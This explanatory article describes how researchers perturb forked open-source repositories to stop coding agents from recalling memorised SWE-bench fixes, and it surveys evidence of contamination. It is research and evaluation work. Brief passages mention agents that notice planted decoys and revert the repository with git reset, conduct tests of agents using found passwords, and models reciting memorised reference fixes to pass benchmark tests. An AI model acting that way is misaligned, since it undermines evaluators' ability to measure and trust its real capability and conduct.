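# Perturbing forked open-source repositories to reduce what language models can recall

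## What does it mean to perturb a forked repository, and why do it?

A software repository holds a project's source code, its tests and documentation, and a record of past changes. Open-source projects publish theirs, often on the hosting site GitHub, and anyone can make a copy, called a fork, and develop it separately. Perturbing a forked repository means deliberately changing the copy before a coding agent starts work in it. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it search files, edit them and run programs without a person choosing each step.

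Researchers alter the copy because the model was probably trained on the original. Companies train language models on public code, and a famous project's source files, bug reports, release notes and discussions can end up in the training data. *Contamination* is the presence of test material, or of the repositories it comes from, in a model's training data. *Memorisation* is a model's ability to reproduce or exploit specific training material without deriving it from the input. A model can be trained on a file without retaining anything usable from it. Perturbation aims to make memorisation useless by giving the agent a *perturbed variant*, an altered copy that replaces the original and no longer matches what the model retained. It doesn't remove contamination, because the model has already been trained.

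### One function, changed four ways

Suppose the file `pagination.py` in a famous web framework contains the following function, which splits a long list of results into pages. The function is invented, but most frameworks have something like it.

```python
def get_page(items, number, per_page=20):
    """Return one page of items, counting pages from 1."""
    if number < 1:
        raise InvalidPage("Page number too low")
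    start = (number - 1) * per_page
    end = start + per_page
    page = items[start:end]
    if not page:
        raise EmptyPage("No results on this page")
    return page
```

It has a bug. A new blog has no posts, so its first page is empty, and the function raises an error instead of returning an empty list. The developers fix this by changing `if not page:` to `if not page and number > 1:`. If a model's training data includes the framework's later history, it also includes this fix.

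Changing the names gives this:

```python
def fetch_leaf(entries, index, leaf_size=20):
    """Return one leaf of entries, counting leaves from 1."""
    if index < 1:
        raise BadLeaf("Page number too low")
    start = (index - 1) * leaf_size
    end = start + leaf_size
    leaf = entries[start:end]
    if not leaf:
        raise BlankLeaf("No results on this page")
    return leaf
```

Every other file that uses the function has to change with it. This requires a *namespace mapping*, which consistently replaces a repository's own names and paths with others. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds its mapping from parts of words. If `Query` maps to `Ledger` and `Set` to `Suite`, a class called `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` can become `Ledger` in other names that contain it. The two error messages in the example above stay the same because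 users can see them and a test may compare them word for word. They still contain the word "page", which leaves a clue to the original.

The code's structure can change while the names stay:

```python
def get_page(items, number, per_page=20):
    """Return one page of items, counting pages from 1."""
    if number >= 1:
        end = number * per_page
        page = items[end - per_page:end]
        if page:
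            return page
        raise EmptyPage("No results on this page")
    raise InvalidPage("Page number too low")
```

This version behaves exactly as the original does, including the bug. The fix is now to change `if page:` to `if page or number == 1:`, so the developers' patch no longer applies as written, although the idea behind it still holds.

Changing the file layout can alter the function's surroundings without changing its text. The function might move from `pagination.py` to `listing/slices.py`, or swap places with its neighbours in the same file. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by moving constants (here, the 20) out of the code into separate data files, and by routing imports, the lines that let one file use another, through chains of four intermediate files.

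Renaming, restructuring and relocation are all *semantics-preserving transformations*, which change how code looks but not what it does. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) define the term strictly in *A Jagged Frontier*. On every possible input, the original and transformed programs must return the same value or raise the same exception, and they must have the same outside effects. If one halts, the other must halt too. Nobody can try every input to a large project, so in practice they run the project's tests on both versions and compare the results test by test.

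A change of behaviour breaks that rule on purpose:

```python
def get_page(items, number, per_page=20):
    """Return one page of items, counting pages from 0."""
    if number < 0:
        raise InvalidPage("Page number too low")
    start = number * per_page
    end = start + per_page
    page = items[start:end]
    if not page:
        raise EmptyPage("No results on this page")
    return page
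```

Page numbers now start at 0. The bug is still there, but the developers' fix, `number > 1`, is now wrong. With that fix, a request for page 1 (now the second page) of a five-item list returns an empty list instead of raising an error. The correct condition is `number > 0`, which an agent can find only by reading the code. This is a *semantic mutation*, a deliberate change to what the code does so that the remembered answer no longer works. It takes the most work of the four changes, because the tests and the rest of the project must match the new behaviour.

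Programs usually make such alterations, choosing partly at random what to alter and where. A number called the *seed* determines the random choices, so reusing a seed reproduces the same variant. Chen and colleagues generate three variants of every task this way, and Mahmud and colleagues generate twenty, so that a result does not depend on one lucky or unlucky set of names.

### How an agent works through a repository

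A model cannot take in a large project at once, so it issues a command, reads the output and decides on the next command. The program that supplies the tools and runs this loop is the *scaffold*. Scaffolds differ a good deal. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes one called SWE-agent, which has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a tool for searching directories and an editing tool that checks the code's syntax. The simpler mini-SWE-agent gives the model an ordinary command line.

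Chen and colleagues sort an agent's actions into navigating, searching, reading, probing (running small pieces of code to see what happens), editing and testing. In one of their cases, the agent has to fix a bug in Django, a widely used Python web framework, which overwrites a display method that a user has written with its own. In the original repository, the agent listed the files, searched for the method's name pattern under `django/db/models/`, opened the file it found, and saw that Django installs its own method without checking for an existing one. In the perturbed variant, the path was `storage_engine/object_models/` and the method had a different name. The agent listed directories, searched source and test files for anything to do with display, found the right place, and then read tests and configuration files to confirm it. It arrived at the same repair after 217 actions instead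 of 37. Although this is a single case, chosen as an illustration, it shows that the agent mainly lost its sense of where to look.

### What a task instance contains

Most of the work on perturbation starts from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a set of 2,294 programming tasks taken from twelve popular Python projects. Each task, called a *task instance*, consists of a repository at a fixed commit (a saved state of the project), a description of the problem, and the tests that a solution must pass. The description is the text of a GitHub issue in which a user reported a bug or asked for a feature. Each instance also comes with the *reference fix*, which is the developers' own patch (a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add). Many papers call it the gold patch.

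To find these tasks, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without the developers' change, and discarded every pull request that didn't make at least one failing test pass.

That last step produces the two kinds of tests. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the unrepaired code and must pass once the issue is fixed. *Pass-to-pass tests* already pass and must still pass after the repair, which catches repairs that break something else. For `get_page`, a fail-to-pass test would check that page 1 of an empty list comes back as an empty list. A pass-to-pass test would check that requesting page 2 of a five-item list produces an error. The agent receives the issue text and the code, but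 not the tests or the reference fix. When the agent has finished, the benchmark applies the agent's patch and runs both sets of tests. The *resolve rate* is the share of runs whose patch passes every test in both sets, and papers call it Pass@1 when the agent attempts each task once.

Jimenez and colleagues report that the average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, excluding tests, while the average reference fix changes 33 lines in one or two files. The issue text averages 195 words. Much of the task is therefore finding the code to change, and a model that can already recall where that code is has a large advantage.

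Many of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them for these problems. The resulting subset of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, is the usual starting point for perturbed variants.

### What a model may bring from training

A model that repairs `get_page` might be recalling the repair itself, `number > 1`. It might be using facts about the project, such as that pagination code is in `pagination.py`, the exception is called `EmptyPage`, and page numbers start at 1. Or it might be using only general knowledge of Python, such as that code which slices lists tends to have errors at the boundaries.

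*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It uses "instance-specific" memorisation for memory of particular tasks and "repository-bias" memorisation for an advantage that extends across the projects in the benchmark. If a model does better on the published tasks than on newer tasks from the same projects, that points to memory of the tasks, while doing better on those projects than on other popular ones points to memory of the projects. This evidence is indirect, since two sets of tasks are never equally hard.

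Perturbation aims to stop an agent from using its memory of the repair or the project, while leaving its general programming knowledge usable. Chen and colleagues therefore exclude Python's built-in functions and outside libraries from their renaming, so that an agent that knows how Python sorts a list can still use that knowledge. New names and a new layout mostly target knowledge of the project. Restructuring targets the remembered wording of the code around the bug, and a change of behaviour directly targets the remembered repair.

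The obvious alternative is to write new tasks. The repair for a *post-cutoff task*, one created after the model's training data were collected, cannot be in those data, but if the task comes from Django, the model can still use what it learned about Django in training.

It is not obvious that knowing a project should count against a model. For someone who maintains Django, an agent that knows Django well is a better agent. The knowledge becomes a problem when people use the score to predict how well the agent will work on other code, as they usually do.

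### Two reasons to do it

The first reason is to make a capability score measure skill. Brand and Denain point out that nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, while most software engineers work on closed-source code that no public model has seen. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination, and compares contamination to letting students see the questions and answers before an exam.

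The two faults can also make each other worse. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A correct fix that gives the function any other name fails, while a model that recalls the developers' patch would know which name to use.

Evaluators can also discard the suspect tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) cites Anthropic's release notes for its model Opus 4.7, which describe screening several SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and leaving the flagged problems out of the headline numbers. This takes less work than perturbation, but it shrinks the benchmark and depends on the screen catching the memorised problems. Perturbation keeps the tasks, their working test environments and the human checking that went into them.

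The other reason is to study agents' conduct rather than their skill. Researchers put agents into staged situations to see, for example, whether they accept a false explanation or use a password they find. These situations need a codebase that the agent has reason to treat as real work. A company's own code would be the most convincing, but it may contain working credentials and customers' data, which are risky to expose to an agent being tested for misconduct. A forked open-source project has the size and untidiness of real software, and researchers can plant fake keys and invented customer records in it.

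*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of how agents hallucinate, uses SWE-bench to examine whether agents look for evidence instead of accepting an issue's plausible but incorrect explanation. It argues that real repositories and issues capture the messiness of software work better than synthetic benchmarks do. But a famous project can also make a staged scenario less believable. If the story presents Django as the in-house billing system of an invented company, a model that recognises Django has good reason to doubt the rest of the story. New names and a new layout make the story easier to believe.

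A variant used to measure capability must pose the same problem as the original at the same difficulty, or the two scores cannot be compared. A conduct study still works if the codebase is harder, and it may not need a reference fix, but it fails if the agent notices that somebody has tampered with the code.

### The central difficulty

The names and layout that help a model recall code also help readers understand it. A newcomer can tell what a function does from the name `get_page`, but would learn less from `fetch_leaf` and nothing from `f17`. Every change that weakens recall may therefore also make the code harder to read or reduce its *naturalness*, meaning how much it resembles something a developer would write.

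When an agent does worse on a perturbed variant, the drop has at least two possible causes, and researchers using similar tools have interpreted it in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues take it mainly as a sign that the agent had relied on familiar surface cues. Li and colleagues designed their changes to require more reading, and the average number of files an agent opened rose from 4.77 to 13.24. They take the drop as a sign that agents reason poorly across many files. Both sets of changes preserve the code's behaviour, so the tests pass or fail as they did before, and their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

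Making a repository look less natural can change how the agent behaves. Some of Mahmud and colleagues' transformations plant decoys, which are pieces of dead code containing words from the issue that turn up when the agent searches for those words. When a variant contained too many decoys, agents often detected the tampering and restored the repository to its earlier state, for instance with `git reset`. The researchers then limited each decoy-planting transformation to ten files, which kept the variants close enough to ordinary code for agents to treat them as such, but also limited how strong the perturbation could be.

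## What do models remember of well-known repositories?

The simplest test of recall is to ask a model about a project without showing it the project. Liang and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, released in 2024 and 2025, the name of a repository and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files. They asked for the path of one file that the fix would have to change. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a path in the reference fix, so the right file name in the wrong folder counted as wrong.

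On SWE-bench Verified, the models named a correct file for 60% to 76% of the tasks, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. Liang and colleagues also built 245 tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are just as likely to be in the training data. They report a best result of 53% on these tasks, although the labels in their chart go up to 56%.

### Recall or a good guess?

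A correct path doesn't prove that the model remembered anything. Suppose an issue is about a needless database query in Django's `ModelBackend.authenticate()`. Someone who knows how web frameworks are usually organised might well guess correctly that the code is in `backends.py` in a folder called `auth`. Some issues quote the path. A model could therefore score highly on a tidy project with informative bug reports without ever having seen it, and reviewers picked the Verified tasks partly because their descriptions were clear.

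Liang and colleagues tried to rule this out by rescoring only the issues that contain no file path or import statement, which leaves 365 of the 500 Verified tasks. o3's score fell from 76% to 70% on Verified and from 55% to 47% on the outside projects, so the gap remained. But the filter is a simple text search, and it keeps issues that mention a telling class or function name.

A better control keeps the same projects and changes only the issues. Liang and colleagues collected 217 issues from the SWE-bench repositories, most of them filed after the benchmark's tasks, and sampled 200 older SWE-bench tasks that are not in the Verified subset. Averaging the ten models' scores in their charts gives the following.

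| Tasks | All issues | Issues without a path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 57% |
| Recent issues, same projects | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular projects | 50% | 37% |

(The paper's prose gives a range of 50% to 68% for the recent issues, but its chart shows 43% to 59%. The averages follow the chart.)

The most likely explanation for the fall from 67% to 50% is that the models had seen the older issues together with their fixes. Good organisation can't explain the fall, because the projects are the same. Clear issue text doesn't explain much of it either, since models score almost as well on the older tasks outside the Verified subset as on those inside it. But nobody matched the old and new issues for difficulty, and part of the fall could be because bugs that turn up late in a mature project are harder to locate. Some models may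 also have trained on some of the recent issues, but that would make the gap smaller.

The same figures cast doubt on the paper's claim of repository-bias memorisation. On average, models were hardly better at identifying file paths for new issues from the twelve SWE-bench projects than for issues from NumPy or pandas. The path test is much stronger evidence that models remember the published tasks than that they remember these projects especially well. Models may still know the layout of Django well, but they seem to know the layout of pandas about as well.

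In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) took a different approach to the question of informative issues. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, once with the issue text alone and once with the issue text plus a list of every file path in the repository. For comparison, they used 500 issues from BeetleBox, a large collection of bugs from many repositories, and two monthly batches from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks. The first author read the BeetleBox issues and replaced the vague ones. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

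| Tasks | Issue only: at least one file | Issue only: every file | With file list: at least one file | With file list: every file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 71% | 63% | 82% | 73% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 45% | 12% | 60% | 18% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 39% | 19% | 82% | 44% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 30% | 8% | 70% | 22% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the "every file" results, where models given only the issue do more than five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. That ratio is probably inflated, because BeetleBox's fixes seem to touch more files and the study does not adjust for this. The "every file" and "at least one file" measures are identical when a fix changes only one file, and their results are close on Verified but far apart on BeetleBox. The "at least one file" measure is fairer, and on it the gap narrows to 71% on Verified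 against 45% on BeetleBox.

The January 2025 batch is the most useful comparison. When given the file list, the model picks a correct file as often as it does on Verified, so the issues seem to be about equally informative. Without the list, its accuracy falls to 39%, compared with 71% on Verified. The model may have memorized the Verified paths, or they may be easier to guess, since the study did not match the projects for size or naming conventions. A test on an invented or private project with conventional file names would show how often the model can succeed by guessing alone, but none of these tests uses such a project.

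### Reproducing the code

A model is less likely to be guessing when it reproduces code word for word. In a second test, Liang and colleagues took each file, deleted the functions that the reference fix changes, and asked the model to write them back in one attempt. The prompt included the rest of the file, the issue, and the names of the missing functions, but not their parameters or documentation. The score is the share of five-token sequences in the model's answer that also occur in the developers' repaired code (a token is a word or a piece of one).

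Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, at 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.7% on the other SWE-bench tasks. Its overlap fell to 18.2% on recent issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects. Any two correct versions of a function share some text, so the lower figures give a rough idea of how much overlap to expect without memory of the fix. The excess on Verified is harder to attribute to skill. Overlap varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3-mini reached only 3.6% on Verified, although it had named the right file for 68% of the same tasks, so a model can evidently be good at locating the file without reproducing the text of the fix.

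Liang and colleagues also compared each answer with the buggy version of the function, to check whether the models remembered the repair or just the file. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were a few percentage points closer to the repaired version. On the recent issues, six of the eight models in this test gave answers closer to the buggy version, as one would expect if they had seen the old code but not its later repair. The differences are small, though, and a model that fails to find the bug will also write something close to the buggy code.

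In the third and most literal test, the model received the lines just before a passage that the reference fix changes, without the issue text, and had to continue them. A task counted as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so it's unclear how often a model would reproduce a passage through competence alone. Some changed passages are a single line, which a good programmer can often predict.

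### Questioning models about individual tasks

The tests so far give every model the same prompt, which may miss things that a model would recall with a better hint. Before altering any repository, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which experts questioned the model. The researchers split each issue in SWE-bench Verified into small pieces of meaning, ordered from general to specific. The model first received the task's identifier and a few of the pieces, with no access to the repository, the reference fix or the tests. After each round, the experts checked the answer against the hidden reference material for task details that the prompt had not yet revealed. They then either revealed more or pressed the model for a more concrete answer.

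The experts sorted the results into four grades, from lowest to highest: no valid recall, recall of the affected files or symbols (such as function and class names), recall of the logic of the repair, and recall of actual patch lines or test details. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% reached the highest grade.

The 65% figure may overstate recall because it includes tasks for which the model only named the right file or symbol. The models that Liang and colleagues tested could also name the right file for about half of the recent issues. The identifier helps models guess too, since it contains the project's name and the pull request number. Chen and colleagues report no comparison group of tasks the models could not have seen, so it is unclear what share their procedure would flag without any recall. The 18% figure is stronger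 evidence because patch lines and test details are much harder to guess, although a detailed issue can almost specify a short fix. It also falls within the range of the exact-continuation test, which used different models and a different method.

OpenAI automated the questioning for its February 2026 audit. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference fix and tests of each Verified task, and let it question three other models for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could reword its prompts, change tactics and even write the opening words of the other model's answer. One judge model graded how much new, task-specific material each answer contained, and for the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples that it published:

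- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier, and reproduced a change to the pattern that Django uses to validate usernames, with the correct line numbers.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method behind a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a code comment from it word for word.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from a Django issue, and produced the exact condition that the developers had added to the login code.

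OpenAI describes the third answer as the exact reference fix, but the answer puts the new check in a different place. Django's developers put it after the code that looks for a missing username under another field name. GPT-5.2 recalled the line but put it before that code, where it would reject users whose usernames that code would have found.

The audit shows that all three models memorised some tasks, but OpenAI does not report how many. OpenAI also ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that it recommends instead. Memorisation was rarer and milder there, and no model produced a complete reference fix.

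Some of the best evidence in the audit came from faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, or roughly a sixth of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require specific implementation details, as in the pylint task with `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour the description doesn't mention. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug in a function that finds modular roots, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Another 5.1% of the audited tasks have other problems.

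GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggests recall. In one, the hidden tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter may have been introduced around version 4.1 or 4.2, that the repository was a development version of 4.1, and that it should therefore add the parameter. It recalled a fact from Django's release notes and used the version number to work out that the fact applied. Renaming a project's classes without changing its version history could still allow this kind of recall.

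### Whether recall affects the work

A model that can recite a fix when questioned may still not use it when solving the task. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) looked for signs that a model was recalling its answers by having Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions with randomness turned down as far as possible. The idea is that a model should repeat an answer it recalls, but its answers will vary if it works them out. The nine tasks include the three from OpenAI's published examples.

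On each of the two Django tasks, the model wrote an identical patch in all five sessions, in under six seconds and without analysing the problem first. The patches closely matched the reference fix and passed the tests, though the model had never seen the repository. On the Astropy task, whose comment the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted from memory, the model analysed the problem first and wrote a different patch each time, none especially close to the developers' version. So material that one model can quote does not necessarily shape its successor's solution.

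Song concludes that contamination is all or nothing, but nine tasks and one model are far too little evidence for that. Repetition is also an imperfect sign of memory. Both Django fixes are a line or two long, and a competent programmer might write the username fix the same way every time. On another Astropy task, the model gave nearly identical patches in all five sessions, but they looked little like the reference fix and could not be applied to the code. Song counts this as contamination too, though the model may simply have made the same mistake each time.

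There is also evidence that models can solve tasks without copying the developers' text. *SWE Atlas* includes refactoring tasks, which ask an agent to reorganise code without changing what it does, and compares the models' patches with the reference fixes. On its two measures of similarity, Opus 4.7 scored 0.10 and 0.16 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.08 and 0.14, well below what reciting the fix would produce. The models may still have remembered where to look.

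Some of the newest models can reproduce much more than a short fix. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents write entire programs from a specification, in 186 tasks based on public GitHub repositories, and measures what share of the twelve-token sequences in each program also occurs in the original code. For Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, that share was more than half on 24 to 30 tasks each, and all three exceeded 97% on at least one. Eight of the other ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never reached half.

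The models gained surprisingly little from this overlap. The three Claude models' resolve rates were 0.6 points lower, 9.6 points higher and 5.3 points higher on the high-overlap tasks than on the rest. Differences of this size could easily be chance, because the high-overlap group has so few tasks and the comparison doesn't adjust for their difficulty. The benchmark's specifications and tests are also newly written, so code that matches the original project may still not do what the task requires.

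## How can a whole repository be renamed without breaking it?

Much of what the models recalled in these tests was tied to names, such as a file path, a method name, or a parameter from a release note. Changing those names can easily break the code, because a large project refers to the same thing by name in many places, and a program can't reliably find them all.

### Why search-and-replace fails

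In `get_page`, the parameter `items` holds the list that the function splits. Replacing `items` with `entries` in every file of the framework would also change `settings.items()`, a call to a Python dictionary method, to `settings.entries()`. Dictionaries have no `entries` method, so the program would crash when it reached that line.

A correct rename changes only the occurrences of a name that refer to the same thing. Misteli (2021), in *Renaming For Everyone*, describes this as preserving a program's name bindings, the links between each use of a name and the declaration that introduced it. A declaration applies only within a certain region, its *scope*, so two functions can each have their own variable named `items`. Imports extend the links across files, and a renaming tool has to follow them even when a file imports a function under another name.

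A new name can also collide with an existing one. In *Sound and Extensible Renaming for Java*, Gąsienica (2009) gives the example of a Java class with a field `x` and a constructor that sets it from a parameter `y`, using `x = y`. If a tool renames the parameter to `x`, the line becomes `x = x`, which still compiles but assigns the parameter to itself and leaves the field unset. Programmers call this *name capture* and fix it by writing `this.x = x`, which refers to the field explicitly. Commercial tools have made such mistakes too. Schäfer, Ekman and de Moor (2008), in *Sound and extensible renaming for java*, found that existing tools checked too little before renaming to guarantee a correct result.

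Inheritance makes capture harder to spot. In Java, a subclass can override a method of its parent class by declaring one with the same name. *Modular Capture Avoidance for Program Transformations* (2019) describes a class `Point` whose subclass `MirroredPoint` has its own `getY` method. An automatic rewrite adds a `getY` method to `Point` and replaces the subclass's use of the parent's `y` with a call to that new method, but the call reaches the subclass's `getY` instead. Renaming a parent's method to a name that a subclass already uses can cause the same error. Renaming the parent's method but not its overrides causes the opposite error, in which the subclass's version no longer replaces the parent's.

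Some uses of a name don't appear in the code as normal references. A program can build a name as text while it runs and then look up the class or method with that name, which programmers call *reflection*. This causes problems for Android developers who use R8, a compiler that makes apps smaller, partly by shortening names. Pai and Weiss (2025) explain in *Configure and troubleshoot R8 Keep Rules* that R8 works out which code an app uses from direct calls, so it can't predict dynamic access. Developers have to write "keep rules" that list what R8 must leave alone. Android Developers' *Add keep rules* lists three common cases that need them: reflection, calls into Java from code in other languages, and serialisation, which means saving objects as data.

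Renaming fields can break serialisation. Guardsquare's *What if I use GSON serialization* describes a library that labels saved data with a class's field names. After renaming, the labels `name` and `last_name` become `a0` and `a1`. The renaming tool picks different names for each build by default, so the next version of the app can't read the old records. A perturbed repository with saved test data would have the same problem whenever the seed changed. Some projects avoid it by fixing the label in an annotation, a marker attached to the code. Google's *compatibility faq* notes that a tool can then rename the field safely, because the label no longer depends on the field's name.

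Configuration files and documentation also mention classes by name, as plain text. IntelliJ IDEA, JetBrains' programming editor, can rename a symbol and update every reference to it across a project, according to JetBrains' *Code refactoring*. But JetBrains' *Rename dialogs* lists separate checkboxes for comments and strings, for documentation and other files, and for dynamic references, with a warning that the last can cause wrong renames. A person has to make those decisions, and can't make them one by one for hundreds of names.

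A library's public functions also have callers outside the repository. In a benchmark, the hidden tests are the callers that matter. If the renamed copy contains `fetch_leaf` but a test still calls `get_page`, even a correct solution fails. Either the tests have to use the new names, or something has to translate between the new names and the old.

### CodeCocoon: renaming the files

CodeCocoon is a tool from JetBrains and Delft University of Technology that rewrites Java code. Its first version, used in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), altered single functions. Drăgoi extended it to whole repositories in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (2026), so that agents could explore, compile and test the altered project. The tool uses the code analysis built into IntelliJ's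 platform to change each name together with its uses, overrides and imports.

The tool first decides what to leave alone:

- **Classes:** it skips classes that non-Java files mention, test classes, generic types, and classes that an outside framework manages, such as those marked `@Entity` for a database or `@Controller` for a web framework.
- **Methods:** it skips getters and setters (methods that read or set one field), standard methods such as `equals` and `toString`, and methods with annotations such as `@Bean` or `@Override`. It also skips methods from interfaces that extend library code, and public methods that nothing in the project calls, since outside programs may call them.
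- **Variables:** it skips public and protected fields, enum constants (fixed lists of named values) and some annotated fields, such as those marked `@Column`, whose names match columns in a database.

These exclusions avoid most of the failures described above without requiring a check of whether each name is at risk. This cautious approach leaves much of the original vocabulary in place. Enum constants, for example, often contain project-specific terms that can help a model trained on the project recall it.

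For each remaining name, CodeCocoon requests a list of replacements from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, ordered from most to least fitting. The prompt for a class includes its kind, fields and methods, while the prompt for a method includes the method's whole body. To save money, the tool sends the variables in a file in batches, with each variable's type and location. It then uses the first suggestion that doesn't collide with an existing name, or keeps the original name if they all collide. Drăgoi reports an average of about 900 renames per task instance, with only a few percent of names skipped at this stage.

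The tests must end up with the same new names as the code, but a language model may suggest different names each time. CodeCocoon solves this with a memory file and two passes:

1. It renames the original code and records each choice in the memory file, under a signature that identifies exactly which class, method or variable it belongs to. The result is the code that the agent will see.
2. It goes back to the original code, adds the benchmark's hidden tests, and repeats the renaming with names from the memory file instead of new suggestions.
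3. It compares the two results. Since they differ only in the added tests, the difference is a test patch written in the new names.

Suppose the first pass renames a class from `PageSplitter` to `ListDivider`. The second pass makes the same change in a hidden test that creates a `PageSplitter`, so the test will compile against the agent's repository. The method relies on the benchmark's test patch changing only test files, which Drăgoi says is true of the tasks in the study.

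The names in the issue text must also be replaced, or the agent would be asked to repair a class that no longer exists. GPT-5 mini receives the issue and the memory file, with instructions to replace the old names and change nothing else. It also updates the description of any new classes or methods that the tests expect. The dataset supplies this description so that a correct solution doesn't fail because the agent picked another name, as could happen in the pylint task with `get_annotation`. Replacing names in prose is risky because the same word may be a variable in one sentence and ordinary English in the next, like "page" in an issue about `get_page`. Drăgoi describes no separate check on the rewritten issues.

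The tool also missed some references in repositories made up of several sub-projects, because IntelliJ's index of the code was incomplete. A few methods kept their old names in some of the places that used them, and the project no longer compiled. Drăgoi gave the errors and the memory file to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with instructions to finish the missed renames or restore the original name. A person then had to check that it had changed nothing else, so the pipeline is not fully automatic.

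To limit the cost, Drăgoi applied the renaming only to files that the reference fix changes and to neighbouring files up to two steps away. An agent could therefore still read familiar code elsewhere in the project. The altered region also surrounds the bug, so a model that knew the project well might in principle notice which names had changed and look there first.

Once built, the variants seem to have worked as reliably as the originals. In the experiment, 78 runs ended with code that didn't compile, 46 of them because the agent had given a new class or method the wrong name. The 78 failures were spread almost evenly, with 18 to 21 each for the original tasks and the three kinds of variant. If the renaming had often left tests and code with different names, the variants should have failed more often than the originals.

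### SchrodingerRepo: translating names for the agent

SchrodingerRepo, a tool by Chen and colleagues, takes a different approach, with four levels of change. The first two leave the files unchanged. Level 1 rewrites the issue, and Level 2 changes the names. Levels 3 and 4 alter the order and wording of the code.

At Level 1, one language model paraphrases the issue, reorders its information, and removes details the task doesn't need, including some identifiers. A second model checks whether the new version has lost or weakened any requirement, and sends it back for correction if so. A human engineer makes the final check. CodeCocoon's rewriting only keeps the issue consistent with the code. Level 1 changes more because it is meant to disrupt a model's memory of the issue's wording, and changing only the names would not be enough to do that.

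Level 2 begins before the agent starts work. The tool parses the repository into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code that distinguishes a class definition from a comment containing the same word. It then collects the names of classes, functions and module-level variables from the tree, as well as the names in import statements. It leaves out names that belong to Python or to outside libraries.

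The tool replaces the remaining names word by word, using a seed to choose the new words. For example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. It keeps each name's style, so a function called `query_set` would become `ledger_suite`. File paths change in the same way. In the Django case described earlier, `fields` became `entries`, `base.py` became `anchor.py`, and the template `get_%s_display`, from which Django builds method names, became `render_%s_label`.

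A translator sits between the agent and the real repository, which keeps its original names. It puts everything the agent reads into the new names, including code, error messages and the issue itself, and converts the agent's commands back before they run. Chen and colleagues don't trace `LedgerSuite` through a session, so the session below is invented, although its folder names come from their Django case.

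| Step | What the agent reads or writes | What the real repository contains or receives |
|---|---|---|
| Search command | `grep -rn "class LedgerSuite" working_repository/` | `grep -rn "class QuerySet" django/` |
| Search result | `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/ledger.py:185:class LedgerSuite:` | `django/db/models/query.py:185:class QuerySet:` |
| Line before the edit | `if isinstance(value, LedgerSuite):` | `if isinstance(value, QuerySet):` |
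| Line after the edit | `if isinstance(value, (LedgerSuite, list)):` | `if isinstance(value, (QuerySet, list)):` |

The agent first sees `LedgerSuite` in the translated issue, and the translator records in a "session notebook" that it stands for `QuerySet`. When the agent uses `grep` to search for the class, the translator converts only the class name and the folder in the command. The search runs on the real files, and the translator converts the real names in the result to the invented ones. The result shows the agent a new file name, `ledger.py`, so the translator records that pair too. The translator converts back only names that are in the notebook, so it doesn't alter a word the agent has used for some other reason.

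When the agent edits `ledger.py`, the change goes into the real `query.py` under the original names. `isinstance` and `list` are Python built-ins, so they stay the same in both files.

SchrodingerRepo doesn't use a patch written by the agent. It compares every file in the final repository with the original version and collects the differences:

submission = ⋃ Diff(*b*<sub>f</sub>, *r′*<sub>f</sub>), for every file *f* that has changed

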